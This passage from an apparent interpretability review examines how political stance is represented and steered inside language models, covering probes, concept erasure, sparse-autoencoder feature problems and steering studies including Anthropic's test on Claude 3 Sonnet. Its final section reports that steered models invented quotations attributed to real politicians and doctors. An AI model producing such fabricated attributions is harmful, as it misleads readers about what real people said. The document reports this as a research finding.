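Another check is to train a probe on some issues and test it on others. If a probe trained on abortion and immigration has learned only the vocabulary of those debates, it will do no better than chance on guns. If it does clearly worse than chance, it has probably learned something like support for bans, which is more common on the right for abortion and on the left for guns. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to individual neurons. It trains a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on each of six topics, then compares their neurons' activations to separate neurons that appear to govern stance across topics from those tied to one topic.

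Researchers who work with existing texts can look for matched pairs instead of writing them. For each formal anti-abortion speech, they can pick a pro-choice speech of similar length and style from the same venue and year. Ideally, both speeches come from one speaker who has argued both sides, as school debaters do. If that isn't possible, no speaker should appear in both the training and the test data.

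The source of a text can easily obscure its subject. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) took embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts, of newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills and sorted them into 21 clusters, ideally one for each policy subject. With one embedding model, the clusters' purity, roughly the share of texts that belong to their cluster's main subject, rose from 0.38 to 0.55 once the researchers removed the information about the source.

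### Four political dimensions instead of one

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate political concepts inside language models. It splits the left–right axis into four dimensions covering 17 topics. GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement for each of 970 news headlines, using terms typical of each side (for example "progressive tax" and "flat tax"), which produced about 10,000 statements. The last column shows how often a probe identified the side correctly in Llama 3 8B, at the best layer for each dimension.

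| Dimension | Left concept | Right concept | Topics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | 3 | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | 4 | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | 5 | 91.6% |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | 5 | 96.5% |

Hu and colleagues compared three ways to find a direction in eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. Probes did best, with average accuracies between 92% and 96% depending on the model. Using the difference between average activations gave accuracies of 64% to 92%. The third method, which takes the direction along which the activations vary most without using the labels, ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%.

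The case for splitting the axis starts from a plot of layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, where right-leaning "market" statements overlap with left-leaning "liberty" ones. This makes sense, since both sets favour less state control. However, a two-dimensional plot of a 4,096-dimensional space can show overlaps that don't exist in the full space. Better evidence comes from a test on new statements from the Eight Values political quiz and a bias quiz by the news site AllSides, in which a single left–right probe lost accuracy while the separate probes stayed accurate.

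The researchers drew this material from existing sources, taking the key terms for their training statements from Eight Values and the headlines from AllSides. The vocabulary differs systematically between the sides, so the probes may partly detect words like "flat tax".

This design is also only a partial grid. The headline stays the same within each pair, which separates position from subject within a dimension. But abortion appears only in the civil dimension and taxes only in the economic one, so a difference between the two dimensions' vectors could come from their topics.

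The framework treats guns as a civil topic and counts liberty as left, although the American left tends to favour gun restrictions. GPT-4o was instructed to play a left-leaning assistant who supports liberty, which is close to a contradiction on guns. This may be one reason why the civil dimension had the lowest probe accuracy in all eight models.

### Whether low correlation shows separate concepts

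Hu and colleagues also measured the similarity between the vectors for different concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, although the first is a left-wing concept and the second a right-wing one. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. They take the drop as a sign that their method separates the two concepts in the deeper layers.

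The vectors are similar early and separate later, but this is weak evidence that the model itself keeps the dimensions apart. The method that produced these vectors ignores the labels, so the early similarity could reflect any property that varies a lot in both sets of texts. Hu and colleagues defined the dimensions not to overlap and assume that their activations don't either, so the later separation is partly built in.

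Differences in vocabulary alone can produce a low cosine similarity. Suppose a model uses a single left–right direction, r, for every issue, and let e and c be two vocabulary directions, with all three perpendicular and of length one. The economic texts add a vocabulary difference of size 3 along e, and the civil texts add one of the same size along c. The researcher's two vectors are then r + 3e and r + 3c, and their similarity is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so they look almost unrelated even though the model has only one political axis.

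A feature that responds to only one concept may still affect others when it is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained feature dictionaries on two small models' activations. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts. Yet when they amplified the feature that best matched a concept, other concepts changed too. On average, the change in the target concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined change in all the others. These edits were very strong, at five times the feature's highest normal activation, so weaker ones might spill over less. Still, the result shows that researchers have to change a feature and observe the output to learn whether it can affect one concept without affecting another.

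In the same experiments, probes recovered the concepts equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, and then got worse. This gives a rough limit on how correlated the concepts in a sample can be. The invented abortion sample is at about that limit, with a correlation of 0.50 between mentioning pregnancy and opposing abortion. Ranking features one at a time would fail on this sample, but a probe trained on all features together could still do reasonably well, because it can learn from the texts that break the pattern.

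### Adjusting for a correlated concept

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed several methods for handling correlated concepts, mostly on BERT, a 2018 language model typically adapted into a classifier. *CausaLM* trains a second copy of BERT to forget one concept and retain another. To measure the effect of adjectives, for example, it trains the copy to produce activations from which a small classifier can't detect adjectives but can still easily detect a control concept, such as the politician under discussion. The estimated effect is the difference between predictions based on the original BERT and those based on the altered copy.

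Without the control concept, training the model to forget the adjectives could also remove information about the politician, and the estimate would include both effects. Feder and colleagues found that an erasure method without such controls tends to overestimate effects. The weakness of their own approach is that it compares two models with different training, although the question is about the original model.

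*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) tested such methods against texts that people had edited by hand. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as food quality, which gave 15,089 texts in total. The true effect of an aspect on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs for two versions of a review that differ in that aspect. For example, changing the food from bad to good raised a BERT classifier's rating by 1.90 stars and human readers' ratings by 1.84.

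Most explanation methods, including *CausaLM*, did worse than a simple baseline that swaps in another real review with the desired combination of aspects. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, which used predicted labels for every aspect while several of the other methods did not. The result is still encouraging for political research, where the equivalent is finding a real text with the same subject and style but the opposite position. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) later trained models to predict these effects, using 19,684 pairs of reviews.

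A third approach edits the activations directly. Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021, a method that erases a concept from a layer to see how the model's predictions change. They erased the concept by repeatedly training a linear classifier for it and removing the direction the classifier used.

In the earlier example, where the activation is (y + n, n) for party y and formality n, one round of removal isn't enough. Removing the best classifier's direction, (1, −1), leaves n + y/2 in both coordinates, from which a new classifier can still predict party with an AUC of about 0.61. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases formality along with party.

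Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem for linear classifiers. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, and they derived the smallest edit that achieves this. For a two-way label such as party, the edit is

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two parties' averages, and w is the direction of the best linear classifier. The formula reads off the party along w and subtracts it along δ. In the example, this turns (y + n, n) into (n, n), which removes the party and keeps the formality.

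When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, with parts of speech as the concept, the old method removed 360 dimensions and still didn't fully erase the concept, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. The conclusion also changed, because the largest effect was at layer 6 with the old method and at layer 11 with LEACE. Much of the earlier effect probably came from removing other information along with the concept.

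They also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Random directions are a rather lenient control for political work, since they are unlikely to carry much information about any subject. A stricter control would erase a non-political property, such as formality, that is about as easy to read from the model's activations.

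*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear classifiers can still recover a concept after linear erasure, and that non-linear edits may damage unrelated information. For example, if left-wing texts have a reading of 0 and right-wing texts have +1 or −1 equally often, the averages match, but the squared reading is 0 for left-wing texts and 1 for right-wing texts. A language model is non-linear, so it could still use the remaining information.

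Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about the source of political texts, and found that it helps less when a label has many values with few texts each. LEACE would therefore have difficulty erasing the identities of several hundred politicians. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tries LEACE without labels by sorting the texts into clusters and erasing the cluster information. This is risky for political texts because the clusters might correspond to the subject or to the position itself.

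### What erasure destroys when subject and position overlap

LEACE removes every average difference between the two classes, including those that come only from the sample. Suppose the invented abortion texts have two readings, one for pregnancy (3 or 0, as before) and one for position (+1 for anti-abortion, −1 for pro-choice). The position reading identifies the side perfectly, so the classifier uses only that reading. But the average pregnancy reading is also 1.5 higher for the anti-abortion texts, so LEACE subtracts 0.75 from it in every anti-abortion text and adds 0.75 in every pro-choice text.

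| Text | Pregnancy reading before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion, mentions pregnancy | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Pro-choice, mentions pregnancy | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| Anti-abortion, no mention | 0 | −0.75 |
| Pro-choice, no mention | 0 | 0.75 |

Both sides now average 1.65, as the method requires. But two texts that mention pregnancy, one from each side, used to have the same reading and now differ by 1.5. If the model's answer changes after this edit, the distorted pregnancy reading could be the reason. Fan and colleagues note in their derivation that when content depends on the erased variable, erasure changes the content too. Their erasers did not reduce scores on standard search and similarity tests, but those tests could miss a distortion confined to one political subject.

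With a balanced grid, the two sides have the same average pregnancy reading, and the edit doesn't change it. Balancing the texts can't help if position and subject overlap in the model itself. For example, a model might have a single reading that is 3 for anti-abortion texts, 1 for pro-choice texts and 0 for everything else. To make the two sides equal, a linear edit has to set the reading to 2 for every text, including recipes. This removes both the difference between the two sides and the difference between an abortion question and a recipe, and either loss could cause a changed answer.

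## How feature dictionaries mix or split correlated concepts

Balanced texts remove one source of confusion, but a sparse autoencoder can introduce another by combining two concepts in one feature or splitting one concept across several. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries, has plenty of examples involving abortion. Each page gives a label written by a language model, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the output tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most.

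One feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has the label "mentions of the term 'abortion'". It raises the model's scores for forms of that word and for "pills", "clinics", "Parenthood", "rights" and "pregnancy". A similar feature in an earlier layer does the same for "contraceptive", "pills", "pregnancy" and "clinics". Neither list indicates a position on abortion, since several of these words often follow "abortion" in ordinary English and an opponent of abortion can also write about "abortion rights". A separate feature for court rulings on abortion raises the score for "Roe" most and is active on only 0.001% of tokens. It comes from a different dictionary, trained on the output of attention heads, so it doesn't show that a single dictionary has split abortion into separate features.

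The table lists seven more features from the site.

| Feature | Automatic label (shortened) | Tokens it raises | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | Medical information on abortion and pregnancy | "because", "whereas" | 7.3% of tokens |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | Political and cultural discussion of abortion | "However", "But", "Unfortunately" | 1.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | "Anti-gun", "anti-abortion", "anti-Christian" | "abortion", "establishment", "war" | 0.042% |
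| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 3 | Pro-life concepts | "quan", "zone", "chai" | 0.74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | Abortion and bipartisan political discussion | "alike", "Carr", "Nolan" | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Pro-choice versus pro-life perspectives | "abortion", "Planned", "unborn" | 0.092% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | Pro-life advocacy | "life", "unborn", "sanctity" | 0.040% |

The first label can't be right, because the feature is active on one token in fourteen, and far fewer tokens than that are about abortion procedures. The "anti-" feature seems to predict how a word beginning with "anti-" will end. It could still be mistaken for a stance feature if only one side's texts contain "anti-abortion". The layer 12 feature's label is puzzling. Its top token fits phrases such as "Democrats and Republicans alike", so the feature may have more to do with naming two opposing groups than with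 abortion.

The Gemma feature looks most like a stance feature, but a second language model described it as responding to the abortion debate in general. To decide between the two labels, a researcher would have to test the feature on pro-choice texts that also use words like "unborn".

### One concept, several features

*Splitting* occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early case in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text.

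In GPT-2, a dictionary of 3,072 features for layer 8 has one feature for pregnancy and abortion together, active on 1.3% of tokens. Two larger dictionaries for the same layer have narrower features. The one with 12,288 features has a feature for abortion, active on 0.064% of tokens, and another for Planned Parenthood. The one with 24,576 has a feature for pregnancy and maternal health. These narrower features may have split off from the broad one, though similar labels don't prove it. A larger dictionary doesn't guarantee narrow features, since the largest of these three also has a feature whose label combines women's rights, child development and contract law.

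Splitting a concept into several features can hide its effect on a model's answers. For example, a dictionary might have one pro-life feature for religious texts and another for legal ones. The religious feature may be inactive on a survey question about abortion law, so removing it would change nothing. A researcher who tested only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model's answer doesn't depend on a pro-life representation.

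Large dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with just one. Training favours the larger dictionary's approach because it keeps fewer features active.

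The same reasoning applies to politics. With ten issues and two sides, a dictionary could describe every position by combining two of twelve features, one for the issue and one for the side, or by using one of twenty features, each for a single position. In the second case it would have an "against abortion" feature and an "against immigration" feature but no general right-wing feature, even if the model itself has one.

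Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features are at least partly compositions of simpler ones.

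### A specific feature takes over from a general one

In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for American cities might activate on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own features. *A Is for Absorption* (2024) identified the problem using a task in which features should indicate a token's first letter. Every token's first letter is known, so the researchers could see where a feature that seemed to track a letter reliably failed to activate.

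Training a dictionary to keep few features active causes absorption. If a text activates both a general concept and a specific one, the dictionary can use one feature instead of two by building the general concept into the specific feature's direction. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept occurs only alongside the general one. It gets worse as dictionaries get larger.

Absorption can produce a false stance feature. In an invented example, every text about abortion activates the model's abortion direction, and half of the pro-life texts also activate a direction for "unborn child" language. The table compares a faithful dictionary with one that has absorbed the abortion concept.

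| Text | Active in the faithful dictionary | Active after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | Abortion | Abortion |
| Pro-life, without "unborn" | Abortion | Abortion |
| Pro-life, with "unborn" | Abortion, unborn | Unborn |

After absorption, the abortion feature is active on all the pro-choice texts but only half of the pro-life ones. A researcher comparing the two sides might therefore call it a pro-choice feature, even though the model's own abortion direction does not differ between them. Ablating the abortion feature would also have no effect on the texts containing "unborn", because the other feature now encodes that they are about abortion.

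### Two concepts in one feature

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary too small to give each concept its own feature mixes correlated concepts. This *hedging* happens because reconstructing two concepts imperfectly can give a smaller total error than reconstructing one perfectly.

One of their examples, relabelled here for politics, has just two concepts and one feature. In 30% of texts only the abortion subject is present, in another 10% the subject and a pro-life position are both present, and the rest contain neither. The two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one. If the feature represents only the subject, the average squared error is 0.10, since the dictionary misses the position in a tenth of the texts. In the simplest kind of autoencoder, the error is smallest, at 0.07, when the feature's direction is

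d ∝ (abortion) + 0.30 × (pro-life)

This feature activates at 0.96 on neutral abortion texts and 1.25 on pro-life ones. It mainly represents the subject of abortion, but it passes a test for stance, and steering with it would push the model slightly towards the pro-life side.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-feature autoencoders on artificial data and found that how the feature mixed two concepts depended on how the concepts were related. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature mixed them even under a stronger penalty on activity. When the two merely tended to occur together, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they tended to occur apart, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept. Pro-life and pro-choice language might also tend to occur apart. If so, a small dictionary could show them as opposite ends of one axis even though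 the model has a separate feature for each.

When the concepts were independent, the feature represented only its own concept, but the autoencoder's constant contained the missing concept at its average strength. The constant in Tam's partisan score might be large because it includes the average of political signals that have no feature in the dictionary.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued the training. If an old feature had been mixing in a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature should shift along the new one's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected along random directions. In Gemma, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. The GPT-2 dictionary with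 the combined pregnancy and abortion feature has 3,072 features, which is within the range where Gemma's hedging was much worse, although that feature might simply represent a broader subject.

Hedging gets worse in small dictionaries and absorption gets worse in large ones, so changing the size can't solve both problems. Nested dictionaries, in which the first few hundred features must reconstruct the activation without the rest, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better scores on most of their quality measures by giving the smaller levels less weight, but they expect both problems to remain.

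### Checking a feature for overlap

The simplest check is the *co-activation rate*, the share of one feature's active tokens on which another is also active. If a supposed pro-life feature is nearly always active with a pregnancy feature, it may represent the subject rather than a pro-life position. Low co-activation is harder to interpret because it can also result from absorption or from features responding to different words. A "pregnancy" feature and an "abortion" feature could be active in all the same texts but never on the same token, so researchers should count co-activation by text as well as by token. Rare features also require a lot of data, since two unrelated features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens will coincide about once in a million tokens.

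A second check is the *cosine similarity* between two features' directions. Leask and colleagues found that when this similarity is high, it is a good substitute for comparing activations. For feature pairs from two GPT-2 dictionaries with a similarity above 0.5, cosine similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features activated.

The similarity between two directions also predicts how steering along one affects the other. If two directions of length one have a similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of the first raises the projection onto the second by 3. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether such overlaps affect the model's output. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from the activations of ten pairs of opposites. Then they steered the activations of 360 words along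 one axis at a time and asked the model to rate the words on the other axes. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call it soft.

The similarity between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of these off-target effects in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 models gave similar results. The effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended ones (about a tenth as large), so its axes are not necessarily more independent. None of the axes were learned-dictionary features, and the study didn't include policy questions. Still, the results make similarity a natural first check when steering affects the wrong issue, as when Anthropic's pro-life feature changed answers about immigration. Low similarity doesn't rule out off-target effects, because later layers can combine two perpendicular signals.

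The third check is the *direct effect on output tokens*, the list on each Neuronpedia page, which is calculated by multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. Liu and Deng (2026) tested these predictions by ablation in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They selected features whose top tokens formed a coherent cluster, mostly variants of one word, and compared each with a feature of similar size without one. Removing the feature with the cluster changed the logit of its top token more than removing the other feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

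The list is much less useful for early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a coherent cluster was near zero in the first layers and passed 50% only at the last. Early features can still affect the answer through later layers. Liu and Deng found many features whose removal changes the next layer's attention pattern, and these needn't favour any recognisable word. So the meaningless tokens listed for the layer 3 "pro-life" feature don't show that its label is wrong. The layer 22 tokens are more informative because they clearly relate to abortion, but they identify the subject rather than a stance. To test for a stance, a researcher should calculate the feature's direct effect on the answer margin, because a feature that raises the score of "unborn" needn't raise "No" relative to "Yes".

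*Feature sensitivity* is the probability that a feature activates on new texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that didn't activate their feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million.

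A feature could score perfectly on the sensitivity test by tracking only a text's subject, not its stance. The test can also miss absorption. If an abortion feature is never active on texts with "unborn", its examples will contain no such texts, and the language model may not write any. The test excludes rare features and features that don't reliably activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these two filters removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionaries.

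A researcher can also check whether a feature reappears in dictionaries of other sizes, or in one retrained from a different random start (a different *seed*). Leask and colleagues compared sizes by inserting features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature's similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, inserting it usually reduced the reconstruction error, so it added something new. Inserting a more similar feature usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half its size. A stance feature that appears at only one size may therefore be real but missing from the others.

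Retraining a dictionary with another seed is a separate test, which checks whether the same features reappear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this problem, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Even a feature that reappears every time could be a mixture, because dictionaries of the same size trained on the same texts learn from the same correlations and may all combine the same concepts.

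### When no single stance feature turns up

A researcher might search a feature dictionary using texts that cover each position on each subject, and find no feature that separates the two sides on abortion. That result applies only to the dictionary, layer and texts tested. The model may still represent the position across many features, within features that also represent the subject, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

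A probe trained on the raw activations can help distinguish these cases. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple probes detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, even with few training examples. If a probe also fails at every layer, the model probably has no linear representation of the position in these texts. If it succeeds, the researcher can divide the gap between the two sides' average scores among the features, as Tam did with the partisan score:

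Δh·ω = Σᵢ Δzᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + Δε·ω

Here ω is the direction of the new probe, and Δ means the pro-life average minus the pro-choice average. The constant cancels because it is the same in both averages.

Suppose the gap is 2.0, forty features together contribute 1.4 with none above 0.1, and the part the dictionary misses (ε) contributes 0.6. The position can then be read from the activations, but it is spread across many features, and 30% of the gap is outside the dictionary. Ablating the features one at a time would probably show little, so it would be better to edit them as a group or edit the probe's direction. If a feature for the subject of abortion contributed 1.0 instead, hedging or absorption would be a likely explanation, and a dictionary of another size might separate the subject from the position.

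These contributions describe how the dictionary divides the probe's score, which the model may not use. If editing the whole group changes the answer, the researcher can attribute the effect to the group, but not to any one feature in it. The researcher would need similar caution with a single clean stance feature, because a larger dictionary might split it by issue or by type of text.

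## Steering experiments: does adding a feature change the answer?

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading a model's activations. A steering experiment alters them to see whether the model's political answer changes. In October 2024, Anthropic published the first detailed test of this on political questions.

### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic chose 29 features from a dictionary of about 34 million. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists them all. Some have political labels, such as left-wing politics, pro-life views and political neutrality. Others concern age, gender or race, and a few, such as Asian food, have no obvious connection to politics. To steer with a feature, Anthropic added a fixed amount of its direction to the residual stream throughout the prompt and the reply. A *steering factor* sets the amount, and a negative factor subtracts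 the direction.

Strong steering makes a model incoherent, so Anthropic looked for a usable range. It tried nine factors between −20 and 20 and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. A set of biomedical questions gave similar results. Durmus's appendix illustrates the decline with the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and", which the model had to complete. With a "gender bias awareness" feature at factor 5, the model did so and added a comment on pronouns for nurses. At factor 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead.

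Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that this range shows only where steering does little damage. A feature with no effect on anything would pass the same test.

Some features do affect political answers within the range. The table gives the change in the share of conservative choices on multiple-choice questions, with ten samples per question.

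| Steered feature | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | not stated | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | not stated | +3.9 |

Anthropic gives these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, since it describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a 25% decrease. They also seem to cover the full steering range from −5 to 5, so part of each effect may come from subtracting the feature.

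The effects on abortion are large and in the direction expected from the features' labels. The effects on immigration are harder to explain, because the pro-life feature moved those answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did, even though the pro-life feature does not appear to be active on texts about immigration.

### Why a pro-life feature might change answers about immigration

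One of at least four possible explanations is that Claude has a *shared ideological factor*, a general left–right variable in its later layers that the pro-life feature feeds into. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning (further training) on one political topic also shifts a model's stance on others, which makes this explanation more plausible.

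The two issues may instead have *overlapping directions*. Steering along the pro-life direction, p, would then also push along m, a direction for opposing immigration. If both have length one, a researcher can remove the overlap by steering with p − (p·m)m, which leaves the reading along m unchanged. The immigration feature in the table is a poor choice for m because steering with it barely moved the answers, so an overlap with it could hardly account for 21.6 points. A direction learned from texts for and against immigration would make a better test.

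A third possibility is a *wrong label*. The pro-life feature might represent something broader, such as support for legal bans. The immigration feature's label describes the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, but text that rejects this idea could also activate the feature. In that case, its small effect would be unsurprising.

Finally, steering may *shift answers toward one option*. If the conservative answer is usually "Yes" or option A, a feature that makes that option more likely will look conservative on both issues. Anthropic's study and its appendix do not report results separately by option order or question wording.

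The explanations make different predictions for three further tests:

| Explanation | Answers on gun control | Immigration effect without the overlap | Immigration effect with reversed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared left–right factor | Move right, against restrictions | Remains | Still favours the anti-immigration side |
| Overlapping directions | Depend on the overlap with guns | Disappears | Still favours the anti-immigration side |
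| Feature for bans | Move left, towards restrictions | Probably remains | Still favours the anti-immigration side |
| Preference for one option | Follow the option | Probably remains | Favours the other side |

Anthropic ran none of these tests, but its comparison with prompting offers a clue. It told the unsteered model to hold a particular view on abortion, then asked it about both issues. Durmus reports these shares of conservative choices:

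| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

Changing "generally for" to "generally against" raised anti-abortion choices by 70 points and anti-immigration choices by half as much, 35 points. With the pro-life feature, the spillover to immigration was 43% of the effect on abortion (21.6 versus 50 points). The similar ratios suggest that the model links the two issues, and that the spillover is not just a flaw in the dictionary.

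The other prompts fit a shared factor less well. Going from "strongly for" to "strongly against" raised anti-immigration choices by less than 8 points. When the prompts described views on immigration instead, a balanced view produced 50.65% anti-abortion choices and strong opposition to immigration produced 51.0%. A left–right factor should have produced a larger gap between these two results. If each question had two options, random guessing would also produce 50%. The same ambiguity affects the neutrality feature, which raised anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets the 50% as neutrality, but a model that ignored what the options said would score the same.

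Anthropic lists several other limitations. It tested 29 features out of millions, relied on multiple-choice questions, and steered the question's tokens as well as the reply's, which may have changed how the model read the question. Adding a constant can also put the model in a state that would never arise from real text. Anthropic suggests alternatives that might avoid this, such as rescaling a feature only where it is already active, or changing one feature only when another is active. It concludes that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

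### Steering with learned political directions

The other political studies steer with directions learned from labelled examples, mostly in open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the weights of the probes they had trained on legislators' voting scores. They asked three models for a statement on each of nine issues and started the reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They varied the steering strength (seven values) and the number of attention heads they changed (six values), which gave 1,134 statements. GPT-4o rated each statement from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Ten people with a mix of party affiliations also rated a sample of the statements, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

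With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked in the intended direction on all nine issues, most reliably on immigration and abortion and less so on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on two events from after Llama 2's training data ends, a 2023 strike by American car workers and a US law called the ADVANCE Act, so the model can't simply have been reproducing partisan text about them from its training data. The opening words "I believe that" make it hard for the model to avoid taking a position, so these results show that steering can change which position it takes when it has to take one. Steering also had an unintended effect on length, making statements on gun control and climate change much longer when the push was to the left.

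Hu and colleagues report that their vectors for separate political dimensions can also steer eight open models toward a chosen leaning.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether directions learned in English work in other languages. They computed a direction for each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B by taking the difference between its average activations on 1,280 liberal texts and 1,280 conservative texts. They then steered 256 heads, a quarter of them, while the model took the Political Compass Test with 11 versions of the instructions. In English, the scores moved the intended way under every version. The same directions also shifted the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

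But the model often stopped giving usable answers in the other languages. In Turkish, the average number of unusable answers on the 62-item test rose from 0.6 to 32.8 when the model was pushed left. In Romanian, it rose from 2.9 to as many as 37.1 when the model was pushed right. In English, it never exceeded 1.4. When more than half the answers are missing, the compass score can change just because it is based on different questions, so it is hard to compare with the score before steering. The pushes were also extremely large. In their main English results, Gurgurov and colleagues pushed each head by 25 standard deviations of its normal variation along its direction.

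### Changed positions, changed style and invented quotations

Tam steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B along the partisan direction from congressional tweets, using 150 prompts on contested issues. Tam shifted the activation at layer 18 by 15% to 30% of its length, choosing this layer because the partisan direction is stable by then and enough later layers remain to process the change.

On some prompts, steering reversed the model's position. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On the $15 minimum wage, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study on workers' gains when steered left, and a Cato Institute study on costs to families when steered right.

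On other prompts, only the style changed. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic senator and the other cited medical associations. A direction that separates the parties' tweets should pick up differences in style as well as position, so a researcher looking for a stance feature can't count a change in partisan tone as a change of answer.

Steering also made the model invent quotations. The rightward Medicare reply attributed a prediction of a "massive tax increase" to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and Tam could find no source for it. Other replies invented quotations from Barack Obama and several well-known doctors. The people quoted were usually from the side the model was steered towards, which suggests that the direction also carries information about party membership.

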